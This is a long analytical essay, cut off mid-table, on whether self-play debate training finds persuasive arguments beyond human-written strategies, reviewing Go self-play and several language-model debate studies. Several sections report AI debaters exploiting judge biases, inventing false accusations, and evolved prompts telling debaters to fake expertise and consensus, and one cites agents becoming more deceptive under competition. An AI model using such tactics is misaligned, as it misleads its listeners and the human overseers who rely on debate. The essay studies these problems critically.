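# Whether self-play debate discovers persuasive arguments beyond human-written strategies

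## What self-play debate is, and what finding a stronger argument would mean

Self-play debate trains a language model by having copies of it argue against each other over a question. A judge, which may be a person or another model, picks the winner, and the training procedure adjusts the model to argue more like the winner. Researchers proposed the method to help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, but it is also relevant to persuasion. A common way to make a model persuasive is to give it a strategy prompt containing human-written advice, such as to open with a story or cite plenty of facts. Self-play doesn't need this advice. If it works for argument as it has for board games, it might discover arguments that no handbook of rhetoric contains.

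The interesting test cases are contested questions, such as whether a country should lower its voting age, on which informed people disagree and there is no known correct answer. No experiment appears to have directly compared self-play with human-written strategies on such questions before a human audience. The evidence is therefore indirect, and how to interpret it depends heavily on what "stronger" and "new" mean.

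### Self-play in Go

The best example of successful self-play comes from Go. In 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. DeepMind had first trained AlphaGo to imitate human experts. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and learned by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the training loop. A neural network starts with random settings. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide a search through 1,600 simulated continuations, then plays a move that the search favours. At the end of the game, the rules of Go determine who won. Training then adjusts the network to predict both the moves the search chose and the winner, which makes the next round of search stronger.

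After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which used the same learning algorithm but started from human games and had some hand-designed features.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design purely to imitate human experts, and this comparison matters more here than either match. The imitation network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attribute the advantage to a method "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". The equivalent test for persuasion would pit a self-play debater against the same model following the best advice people can give it.

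### From Go to debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) applied the idea to language. In their zero-sum game, two AI debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In their running example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who would never have thought of the passport can still weigh each point as it comes up. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and his colleagues say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

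AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, has been described as a debater whose judge is the rules of Go. Debaters can be trained in a similar way. At first, a weak debater only has to beat an equally weak copy of itself. As one copy improves, the other faces a stronger opponent, so the difficulty rises automatically.

The 2018 proposal aimed at honest answers and let debaters choose which answer to defend, even if both chose the same one. Later experiments have often assigned the sides. Arnesen, Rein and Michael did so in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), where they trained debaters by self-play on reading-comprehension questions. Assigned sides are the natural arrangement for a contested question.

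In its strongest form, the hope is that self-play debate can find persuasive arguments that people would not have written themselves. A person who writes down a persuasive strategy generalises from audiences and opponents they have already met, whereas a self-play opponent attacks the specific argument in front of it, is rewarded for finding the flaw, and improves between rounds. Weak arguments lose and drop out, so those left after millions of exchanges would have withstood more hostile scrutiny than any human author could give a draft. Nobody would have to think of these arguments beforehand, because someone would only need to recognise which argument won.

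### The game, and who scores it

A simplified debate has two moves. A debater picks an argument *a*, and an opponent who has read it picks a reply *c*. The judge gives the debater a score *J(a, c)* between 0 and 1, and the opponent receives 1 − *J(a, c)*. Real training runs use scores of this kind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) poll an AI judge eight times on each debate, so six votes out of eight give one side 0.75 and the other 0.25.

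The opponent's best reply is the one that pushes *J* lowest. The debater should therefore look for the argument whose worst case is best:

*a\** = argmax over *a* of [ min over *c* of *J(a, c)* ]

Suppose there are two arguments and two possible replies, with these scores for the debater:

| | Weak reply | Strong reply | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Argument B | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

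A debater that trains against an opponent capable only of the weak reply learns to use A, because A scores 0.90 and B scores 0.60. In self-play the opponent improves too. Once it finds the strong reply, A's score falls to 0.30 and the debater switches to B, which is duller but holds up better. This is the sense in which self-play is supposed to find stronger arguments. A campaign manager may mean something different by "stronger", because people who read a leaflet hear no reply, and A may well persuade them more than B does.

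The example also assumes that the opponent will find the strong reply, but the opponent is a copy of the debater and may share its blind spots. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory guaranteeing that self-play converges to optimal play, and they worried about cycles in which both sides become honest, forget how to expose a lie, and then lose to the next liar. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes an adversary trained to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program. It won more than 97% of its games by luring KataGo into blunders, not by playing Go well, and its method was simple enough for human experts to copy. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, and newly trained adversaries got past all of them. KataGo therefore reached superhuman strength without discovering the most damaging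 replies to its play, even though the result of a Go game is beyond dispute.

Suppose the same arguments go before a second judge, who cannot follow the strong reply because it is a technical correction. A now scores 0.70 against that reply. A's worst case is therefore 0.70, while B's is still 0.55, so self-play selects A. In this game, "strongest" always means strongest before a particular judge.

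In Go this hardly matters, because the rules determine who wins. Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero no human games, but they gave it the exact rules, including the scoring, which a novice can apply as well as a champion. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) concedes that few problems arrive as a two-player game with a definite winner. Where a question has a correct answer, theory can partly make up for that. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) set each side's payoff by the probability that a verifier accepts its case, and show that for suitable problems the side arguing for the correct answer can always secure the larger expected payoff. That guarantee doesn't apply to questions without a correct answer, such as what the voting age should be. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute made a similar criticism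 of the early debate experiments in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, saying that their questions had clearly right and wrong answers, while many real questions do not.

If a judge makes systematic errors, a debater can win by exploiting them instead of by making better arguments, which is called judge exploitation. An early, small experiment by Irving and colleagues showed a hint of this. Two players debated which handwritten digit an image showed, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each revealed a few pixels to an image classifier that served as judge. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six. But the lies that still succeeded clustered on the digits 8 and 9. A 5 was particularly easy to pass off as an 8, probably because players could reveal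 only inked pixels, so an honest player could not point to the blank paper where an 8 would have had ink. The weakness may be cruder in language debates. Kenton and colleagues' critic won almost every debate by writing at length until the researchers imposed a word limit.

With digits or mathematics, an experimenter can catch this by comparing the judge's verdicts with the answer key. Contested questions have no answer key, and the judge's score doesn't distinguish a strong argument from an effective trick. The best available check is probably to try the argument on other judges. If it wins before one model but fails before other models or people, it most likely won because of a quirk in the first model.

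### Persuasive, good, true, new

Much of the confusion in this area comes from using one word for several properties. Persuasiveness depends on the listeners, and experimenters usually measure it as a persuasive effect, which is the shift in a group's agreement with a claim, in percentage points, compared with a control group that did not hear the argument. Argument quality is how well the argument meets stated criteria, such as whether its premises are relevant and support the conclusion. A high-quality argument can still fail to persuade its listeners. Truth is a property of the claim, and people can argue badly for a true claim.

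These properties do not always occur together in practice. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), copies of one strong model debated little-known scientific and technical matters, with one side defending a true statement and the other a false one. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. Accuracy did not improve in consultancy, where a single model argues its case unopposed, so the opponent evidently helped. Yet even with an equally able model rebutting every falsehood, more than two judgments in five still went to the false side. When judges in like-minded panels deliberated together, those in a minority gave up correct answers more readily than incorrect ones, although the pattern reversed in more diverse panels. A procedure that rewards any winning argument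 will therefore pick up some that mislead judges, along with the good ones.

"New" also needs defining. A new argument brings in a consideration or inference that nobody had offered on that question. A new tactic is a way of conducting the exchange that carries over from topic to topic, such as conceding a small point just before pressing a large one. A model can also just do an old thing more often. If it cited statistics in a third of its speeches before training and in nearly all of them afterwards, its win rate might jump without any new argument or tactic. Win rates cannot distinguish these cases, so a study has to examine the transcripts.

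In Go, archives of human games make it possible to check whether a program's strategy is new. Silver and colleagues logged when standard corner sequences first appeared in AlphaGo Zero's games and how often the program used them afterward. It rediscovered several that professionals play, favoured some for a while, and ended up preferring variations previously unknown. Even in Go, though, novelty can be hard to judge. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that the most famous machine move, the 37th of AlphaGo's second game against Lee, had a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from a human player by AlphaGo's own estimate. That makes the move rare, but not necessarily unknown. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* nonetheless classes it as knowledge unique to machines. Both descriptions seem fair, since any player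 could have made the move but hardly any would have seen why it was good. Debate has no comparable archive of every argument people have made about the voting age, so claims of novelty there will always be less certain.

### How hard it is to find a persuasive message

There is some theoretical reason to think people have left persuasive arguments undiscovered. Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, models a persuader who holds a set of true facts and chooses which to disclose. Each disclosed fact rules out some of the ways the world might be, and the listener uses the laws of probability to recalculate how likely the persuader's claim is. The problem is whether some selection *R* of the facts *F₁* to *F_N* makes the probability of the claim *E* given *R* at least a threshold *p*.

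Checking a proposed selection takes one calculation, but finding one is much harder because facts change each other's meaning. For example, a suspect's phone staying at home all evening suggests innocence, until the listener also learns that the suspect had lent the phone to a brother. The persuader therefore cannot score the facts one at a time and keep the best, and 40 facts already allow about a trillion selections. Wojtowicz shows that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the number of facts, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Adopting a message is easier, since the listener only has to follow the calculation. Wojtowicz suggests that this difference in difficulty is why people can be persuaded even when all the relevant information is public, because they had never put those particular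 facts together.

Wojtowicz's original proof contained a mistake. It relied on the case where the persuader must produce complete certainty, and *Complexity Results of Persuasion* (Grastien, 2025) shows that this case is easy, because the persuader can disclose everything, and if that fails, no smaller selection will work. The paper also gives a new proof that the general problem is NP-hard, so the conclusion stands.

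Go shows the same gap between finding a strategy and adopting it. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites a marked rise in innovation in human players' openings once they could study with superhuman programs. But *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* calls game play a rare example of machine-discovered strategies changing human ones.

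The theorem is only mildly encouraging for automated search. Human-written strategies are rules of thumb for exploring an enormous space, and nothing suggests that they have exhausted it, but the problem is hard for machines too. In *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) take the theorem to explain why language models are particularly adept at persuasion, which does not follow. Their experiments are better evidence, because an automated search over prompts found effective strategies in small games about recommendation letters and courtrooms, with language models playing both persuader and listener. That is compatible with the theorem, which concerns the worst case. Wojtowicz notes that some persuasion problems are easy, such as picking out the favourable results from a pile of noisy measurements.

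The model also leaves out an opponent and a listener who can make mistakes, both of which matter for debate. Adding an opponent changes the problem from finding a message that works to finding one that works against every reply, which Irving and colleagues place a level higher in the hierarchy of computational difficulty. A search aimed at a fallible judge may never have to solve the hard problem if the judge favors longer arguments, which are easy to write.

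### Training methods and ratings

Experimenters run the search in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the model produces a response and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the model's weights (the internal settings that determine its behaviour) to make highly rewarded responses more likely. Preference tuning takes two responses and a verdict on which is better, then raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Best-of-N samples N responses, scores them and keeps the top one, without changing the weights.

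The choice between best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning limits what a study can find. If a winning argument appears once in a thousand samples, best-of-16 will include it in fewer than 2% of attempts. Reinforcement learning can reach it gradually, by making partial versions more common and then building on them, but it can also learn to exploit a judge's weaknesses in the same way.

Many studies report progress as an Elo rating, a score computed from wins and losses. If two players have ratings *R_A* and *R_B*, the predicted chance that A wins is

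P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R_B* − *R_A*)/400))

A player with a 200-point lead in Elo rating wins about three games in four, and a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten in eleven. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 against AlphaGo Master's 4,858 predicts 87 wins in 100 games, close to the 89 it won in their match. No human Go player has been rated above 3,900.

Ratings only compare players within one pool. Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against human professionals when they computed its ratings, because self-play alone would have inflated them. A language model that gains 200 points by debating earlier copies of itself before a single AI judge has learned to beat those copies before that judge. Its rating can't be used to predict how it would fare with a human audience until people are included in the pool.

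## Debaters trained by self-play on reading comprehension

One of the first attempts to train language models by self-play debate used comprehension questions about old science-fiction stories. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael report that the training made a small model much better at winning debates and its judge slightly better at picking the right answer. The speeches matter more than either score for the question of whether self-play discovers persuasive arguments beyond human-written strategies.

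### A story the judge cannot read

The questions come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a multiple-choice reading test. Hired writers read passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and wrote questions with four possible answers. Some readers then answered with no time limit, while others had 45 seconds per question. Pang and colleagues kept a question only if a majority agreed on the answer and most of the untimed readers found it clear. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 passed. About half of these make up a hard subset, which most of the timed readers got wrong.

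Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, turned the reading comprehension test into a debate. Two debaters read the story, and one defends the correct answer while the other defends a tempting wrong one. The judge can't read the story and sees only the speeches and any passages the debaters quote, which software marks as genuine. The debaters therefore know more than the judge, and experimenters can check the verdict against the answer key.

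With human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, judges chose the right answer 84% of the time. In consultancy, where half the assigned answers were wrong, they chose it 74% of the time. Debate had no such advantage when OpenAI's GPT-4 did the arguing, as judges were right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 quoted the story far less than the human debaters did, and it was bad at arguing for wrong answers.

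### Picking the best of sixteen

The forerunner of the self-play experiment involved no training. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used best-of-N sampling. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech, and a scoring model that had not read the story picked the one it rated most persuasive. The judge's accuracy depended heavily on the format:

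| What the judge had | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also ran a tournament among 20 debaters of varying strength. The judge was more accurate when a strong debater argued against a copy of itself than when a weak one did. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants misled the judge more often. Stronger debaters used more and longer genuine quotes. Model judges favoured longer speeches even when the arguments were worse, so the experimenters had to cap the length.

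Khan and colleagues only chose among speeches that the model could already write, although Quanta Magazine described their debaters as trained to be persuasive. The benefit of sampling more speeches levelled off at about 16.

The one earlier attempt to train debaters on this task, *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023), used reinforcement learning on Claude 2. The debaters' Elo ratings rose, but stronger debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate.

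### How the self-play training worked

Arnesen and colleagues first trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, to imitate existing debate speeches. Human debaters wrote 564 of these in Michael's experiments. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the other 2,010 in Khan's experiments, and each of those was the best of 32 attempts. A human-written prompt also told the model to be concise, support every statement with evidence and criticise the other side. This approach is closer to the original AlphaGo, which began by imitating people, than to AlphaGo Zero.

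The self-play debates had two rounds. Each side wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, and then both replied. In each practice debate, one side wrote two versions of every speech, so the debate branched into four complete transcripts. The judge read each transcript and estimated the probability that this side was right. A speech's score was the average of those probabilities over the transcripts that contained it.

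Suppose one opening leads to final probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, while the alternative leads to 0.5 and 0.3. The two openings score 0.7 and 0.4. Training compares them using the formula

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(*C₁* − *C₂*)))

where *C₁* and *C₂* are the scores and P is how strongly the model should favour the first opening over the second. Here P is 0.89. If the scores had been 0.70 and 0.65, P would have been only 0.59, so a narrow win changes the model less than a clear one. Training adjusts the weights to bring the model's own preference between the two speeches close to P, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Standard preference tuning records only which speech did better, and it produced a weaker debater in their tests.

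The judge was another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which Arnesen and colleagues had trained on the verdicts of human judges in the two earlier studies. Without that training, it was overconfident and sided with consultants 72% of the time, although half of them were defending wrong answers. The debaters' reward therefore came from a model imitating human judges and did not use the answer key.

Two rounds of training on 1,252 questions produced roughly 20,000 judged transcripts, far fewer than the millions of games AlphaGo Zero played. The model generated fresh debates only twice, first as the imitation model and then after one round of improvement, so it had little chance to face the steadily rising difficulty that makes self-play so effective in Go.

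### More wins, and a small gain in accuracy

Arnesen and colleagues held a tournament among checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training. The starting model, trained only by imitation, won 31% of its rounds against the others, and the fully trained model won 67%. In rounds between these two, the fully trained model won 82.5% of the time.

That last figure is the closest this experiment comes to comparing self-play with human-written strategies, since the losing model had learned partly from human debaters and followed a human-written prompt. But that model imitated the debaters poorly, and in the published transcripts it often repeats the same few sentences until its speech runs out. Beating it doesn't show that the trained model could beat the human debaters, whom it never faced.

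On a test set of 433 questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with the imitation model. Arnesen and colleagues report a p-value below one in a million, so a difference this large would almost never arise by chance if training had no effect. With one debate per question, each accuracy figure would have a standard error of about two points, so they presumably pooled many debates to get such a small p-value. I would treat the gain as real but modest.

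Consultancy training, by contrast, made the consultants more convincing whether or not they were right. The judge accepted the starting consultant's answer 36% of the time and the fully trained consultant's 50% of the time (a later passage of the same paper gives 52%), but it was no more accurate. The extra acceptances must therefore have gone to wrong answers about as often as to right ones. Half the consultants were defending correct answers, so a 50% acceptance rate does not in itself show that the judge was gullible, and the judge had been too sceptical at the start.

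### What changed in the speeches

The clearest change was in how much the models quoted. The fully trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words than the imitation model's. Consultants quoted 70% less, although that estimate is very noisy. Of what the final consultant quoted in its second speech, 98% had already appeared in its first.

Longer speeches probably don't explain the wins. Nearly every speech in the published transcripts breaks off mid-sentence, both before and after training, which suggests that all the models hit the same length limit. The trained debater used more of its speeches for text taken directly from the story.

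Rebuttal added surprisingly little to the judge's accuracy. To isolate its effect, Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge two consultants side by side, each arguing for a different answer without having seen the other's speeches. Averaged over all stages of training, the judge was right 75% of the time in this setup and 77% of the time in debate. Accuracy was 72% when the judge assessed the two consultants separately and the experimenters averaged the verdicts, and 68% with a single consultant. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from letting the judge hear and compare both sides. The judge was also as accurate when debaters gave only opening speeches, with no chance to reply, as when debates had two rounds.

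This fits poorly with the idea that self-play finds strong arguments because an opponent attacks the weak ones. Still, having an opponent during training did seem to matter. In the one-speech format, debaters and paired consultants face the judge in the same way and differ only in how they were trained. In the second half of training, the judge was more accurate with every debate checkpoint than with any consultancy checkpoint, though the difference from the final consultant was not statistically significant. Arnesen and colleagues suggest that an unsupported claim looks worse next to a well-evidenced speech. If so, the opponent improves the debater mainly by giving the judge another speech for comparison.

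The learned style also worked on a judge that had played no part in training. Arnesen and colleagues had an untrained GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, judge the same checkpoints. Win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters and 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had evidently learned some habits that appealed mainly to their own judge, while the debaters had learned something more general. But the two judges are closely related models, so the high correlation for debaters doesn't show that people would rank the checkpoints similarly.

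### Discovery or better use of evidence

Quoting the text was already a familiar tactic. The prompt called for evidence, the human debaters had quoted heavily, and Khan and colleagues' stronger debaters quoted more without any training. Judging by the word counts, self-play taught a small model to quote more often.

Some of this could reasonably be called discovery. A debater who has the story must choose which passages to quote, which is a version of Wojtowicz's problem of choosing which facts to disclose. A telling passage that nobody had thought to use would be a new argument about that question. People do leave such passages unused. Michael and colleagues found that the honest debater had failed to present important evidence in 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict. Radhakrishnan's debaters won more often while quoting about as much as before, and a blind reading of about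 30 debates suggested that they were getting better at finding the best evidence. That impression is rough, but finding better evidence is closer to discovery than quoting more words. To settle the matter, someone would have to compare the passages that trained debaters choose with those that skilled people choose for the same questions.

The published transcripts show little sign of brilliant choices. In one debate, the question is what the narrator wanted to ask his girlfriend. One side answers "to live with him for awhile" and the other "to marry him forever". Before debate training, Llama addresses the "esteemed judge" at length and quotes nothing. After self-play, the debater arguing for marriage quotes some relevant lines from the narrator's rehearsed proposals, then pads its case with a long passage about him kicking a lift door.

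Its opponent accuses the other side of using a quote that isn't in the story, then reproduces the same sentence, word for word, as the genuine version. It had already made the accusation in its opening speech, before it could have seen any quote from the other side. The imitation model's speeches on the same question contain no such accusation, so self-play may have encouraged this tactic. It may equally be a garbled habit from the imitation data, since debaters in Khan's experiments sometimes did use fake quotes. Arnesen and colleagues print debates on only two randomly chosen questions, which is too few to tell whether the false accusation won any votes. If it did, it would be a crude form of judge exploitation.

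Both experiments used debaters that are now dated, GPT-4-Turbo and a model with 8 billion parameters. Newer work has gone further. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) evolves written strategies on the same dataset, and Kenton and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a much more capable model on mathematics. The 8-billion-parameter debater's weak performance after two rounds of training is poor evidence about what a current model could find.

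### Why contested questions are different

The other limitation is the task itself, which a stronger model would not change. Pang and colleagues removed questions that most readers found ambiguous, so the dataset excludes, as far as possible, questions on which informed readers disagree. A few arguable ones remained, and Michael and colleagues' debaters rated about 10% of their questions as completely ambiguous. Even on those, judges were scored on whether they guessed the answer that the question's author had marked as correct, and a question such as what the voting age should be has no such answer.

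In these debates, genuine quotes also tie winning to the truth, a link most public arguments lack. In a dispute over the voting age, for example, both sides can quote real statistics and real teenagers, and they often argue about which of this evidence should count. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotes and left only arguments, judges became less accurate, because debaters on the wrong side could lie more easily. When they allowed only quotes, judges were more accurate than with quotes and arguments together. So the persuasive prose helped the wrong side on balance, and the quotes limited this effect.

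The listeners also differ. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55% for each answer, as one would expect with an unfamiliar story. People come to political questions with opinions, and Michael and colleagues expressly leave open how debate would fare against strong existing views or on ideologically charged issues. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this line of work, Michael says that a debater needs to understand its listener's values to know which arguments are relevant, and that these values vary. For example, an argument that voting is a right may persuade one listener but not another who cares mainly about competent government, whereas a passage that settles what happened in a story settles it for every reader.

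Arnesen and colleagues also needed the answer key to show that their consultants had become more convincing without making the judge any more accurate. On a topic with no answer key, such as the voting age, the rise from 36% to 50% would have looked like progress.

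## Evolving debate strategies from human-written seeds

Arnesen and colleagues' self-play changed a model's weights, so researchers had to use its speeches to infer what it had learned. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues keep the weights fixed and use competition to revise the strategy prompts from one round to the next. Copies of one model still debate each other, but each follows a different written strategy. People wrote the initial strategies, so anyone can read them side by side with the strategies that evolved from them.

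The method is an evolutionary prompt search. A program scores a population of prompts, discards the weak ones and has a language model write variations on the rest. *Tournament of Prompts* (Nair, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) had already used debates and Elo ratings for the scoring. DebateQD, Reedi and colleagues' version, adds a rule from "quality-diversity" algorithms. Prompts compete only within their own family, so one successful style can't crowd out the others.

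### From 35 seeds to 20 generations

Reedi and colleagues began with 35 short prompts, five in each of seven families:

| Family | Two of the five seeds |
|---|---|
| Rationality | "You use statistics to win debates"; "You use sharp analogies to win the debate" |
| Social proof | "There is a rise of feminism"; "Lots of people believe in supernatural" |
| Authority | "You're god"; "You're a member of freemasons" |
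| Liking | "Use flattery towards your interlocutor"; "You are empathetic with your interlocutor" |
| Emotional appeal | "You are a serial killer"; "Your father just died yesterday" |
| Deception | "You lie"; "You try to manipulate" |
| Inept persuasion | "You use logical fallacies"; "You use incoherent arguments" |

The evolution then repeats the same steps:

1. The strategies debate hard questions from the reading test that Arnesen and colleagues used, before a judge who can't see the story. Speeches have a limit of 150 words. Each pair of strategies meets in four versions of the debate, so that both argue the right and the wrong answer and both get to speak first.
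2. The judge answers "1" or "2", and the program records how much probability it gave each answer, so a narrow win counts for less than a clear one.
3. Strategies meet opponents of similar rank, as in a chess tournament. For 35 strategies this takes six rounds and about 100 pairings, where a full league would need 595.
4. The program converts the results into Elo ratings and removes the lower half of each family. In the inept family it removes the upper half, as a check that selection does what it should.
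5. A model called the mutator reads the survivors and writes replacements. Its instructions ask for prompts that are more persuasive, work on many topics, stay in the family and run to no more than 200 words.

After 20 generations, Reedi and colleagues tested the 15 highest-rated prompts on new questions. The debaters, judge and mutator all used Alibaba's open model Qwen 2.5, in versions with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters.

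The persuasion rating doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so the procedure could run unchanged on a question like what the voting age should be, although Reedi and colleagues did not try this. Their published prompts don't provide for verified quotes, so the judge apparently had to take the debaters' word for everything.

### A lead of 132 points

For comparison, Reedi and colleagues had a model write prompts from the same seeds without any competition. This baseline, StaticGen, drew three seeds at random from each family and produced as many prompts as a full evolutionary run (385 for 20 generations), but it never built on its own output. Leaving out the inept family, the evolved prompts had a mean Elo rating of 544 and the StaticGen prompts 412. If all of them had played in one pool, the expected win rate for an average evolved prompt against an average StaticGen prompt would be

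1 / (1 + 10^(−132/400)) ≈ 0.68

That reading requires matches between the two groups, and Reedi and colleagues report none. They put both groups through the same debate protocol, but that doesn't mean the groups played each other.

The ratings look more like they came from separate pools. The fitting procedure starts every prompt at 400 and responds only to differences between ratings, so a pool's average should stay near 400 however good its members are. StaticGen's average of 412, which excludes its worst family, is about what one would expect if its prompts had only played one another. The evolved prompts could average 544 because their pool still contained the results of the ancestors they had displaced. If so, the 132-point gap doesn't measure an advantage over StaticGen.

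A seed's rating can change substantially for reasons unrelated to its quality. In the published example of the deception family, "You try to manipulate" survived unchanged for at least 15 generations while its rating rose from 485 to 628. That increase is larger than the gap between the evolved prompts and StaticGen. Some of it may be noise in the first estimate, but most of it probably reflects changes in the competing prompts.

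Reedi and colleagues also describe the gap as a 32% improvement, but that percentage has no real meaning because the zero point of an Elo scale is arbitrary. If they had started all ratings at 1,400, the same gap would have been 9%.

Even with a shared pool, the comparison would have favoured evolution, because it apparently sets prompts that survived repeated selection against a whole unselected batch. Running the StaticGen prompts through a tournament and keeping the best would have been closer to best-of-N and might have closed much of the gap without any rewriting. Selection did work in a narrow sense, since evolved prompts beat the ones they replaced with this judge, and the inept family got steadily worse, as intended.

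### What the evolved prompts advise

In a run with the smallest model and 100 questions, the rationality family led for most of the evolution and passed 750 points by generation 16. The deception family overtook it in the last two generations. Reedi's bachelor's thesis on the same experiment, *Optimizing LLMs for Persuasion Improves Generalization*, reports that gains had levelled off by then. The change of lead could easily be chance, because both families had almost stopped improving and this was a single example run.

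However, separate evidence suggests that competition of this kind favours deception. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had model agents bid for contracts before a client model that could not check their claims, then rewrite their own instructions after seeing the results. One agent, a newer Qwen model with no instructions about lying, won 8% of contracts at first and 44% later, while the share of its turns that contained a deceptive claim rose from 52% to 68%. All the agents had lied in more than 80% of sessions before any rewriting, so competition increased deception that was already common.

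The deceptive prompts DebateQD produced are surprisingly uniform. In the published example, all five members of generation 20 begin "To convincingly win this debate" and instruct the debater to pose as something like "the leading authority on the topic", to describe "specific achievements and experiences", and to stress that experts agree. A debater discussing what a character in a science-fiction story wanted would have to invent these achievements, which would be irrelevant even if real.

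This strategy isn't new. The deception family's seeds included "You overemphasize things like your qualifications" and "You falsely claim that everyone supports something". The evolved prompts combine the two and add instructions for delivering them. They also overlap with what the authority and social proof families were meant to cover, so the success of "deception" is partly due to claims of expertise and popular support. At most, the search found that these two tactics work well together, which a speechwriter could have predicted.

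It probably also found a weakness in the judge. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that model judges, including versions of Qwen 2.5, tended to give slightly higher marks to wrong mathematical solutions when the text claimed an expert's approval. Reedi acknowledges that a biased judge could undermine the optimisation. Neither the thesis nor the paper reports trying the evolved prompts on people or on another family of models.

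The mutator also had to write prompts that suit many topics, so it could produce new tactics but not new arguments about a particular question. The debates themselves might still have contained new arguments, but Reedi and colleagues leave a close reading of the transcripts to future work.

It is also unclear whether the rewriting helped much. In one run, the average rationality prompt grew from about 10 words to more than 200, and its language became more complex. Reedi and colleagues suggest that longer prompts may give more useful instructions, but they also note that model judges tend to favour length, and that models that repeatedly rewrite a text tend to push it towards a fixed length whether or not this helps. The last explanation is quite plausible, because the four-word seed "You try to manipulate" was still within 17 points of the best prompt in its family at generation 15, which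 implies winning about 48% of debates against that prompt.

The paper also reports that evolution made the prompts more diverse, which can be true despite the near-copies. Reedi and colleagues converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured the average distance between pairs. The average was 0.366 for the evolved prompts and 0.296 for the StaticGen prompts. The rules keep the seven families apart, so distances between families can keep the average high while the prompts within a family become almost identical. The measure also covers every prompt generated during the run, so it compares terse early prompts with wordy late ones.

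Early convergence is a familiar problem in evolutionary search. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) tests several remedies, such as restarting the population when progress stalls.

Convergence isn't always a bad sign, though. *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (2026) describes two evolutionary runs on an instruction-following test that produced the same three-stage prompt without being directed to. The prompt has the model list the constraints in a request, apply a rule about exact repetition, and check the finished answer against the list. That structure plausibly reflects what the task requires, whereas prompts in DebateQD only had to satisfy a Qwen judge.

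### Persuasion against truth

Reedi and colleagues built DebateQD mainly to test a different claim, that optimising for persuasion generalises better than optimising for truth. Evolved prompts can overfit their practice questions. In one run in *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*, accuracy fell from 94.7% on the questions used to select prompts to 64.8% on new ones.

They argue that a debater rewarded for truth does best by just stating the right answer, so it has little reason to develop an explanation that would carry over to other questions. Persuading a sceptical judge, however, requires a debater to give reasons and anticipate objections, and those skills should transfer.

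To test this, they ran a second kind of tournament in which strategies worked in pairs. One defended each answer, and the pair scored when the judge chose the correct one. The measure of interest is the generalisation gap, which is accuracy on the training questions minus accuracy on new questions. A large positive gap means that a strategy did well in practice and worse afterwards. The table gives the gap in percentage points, with persuasion first and truth second:

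| Questions in each set | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion | 72 billion |
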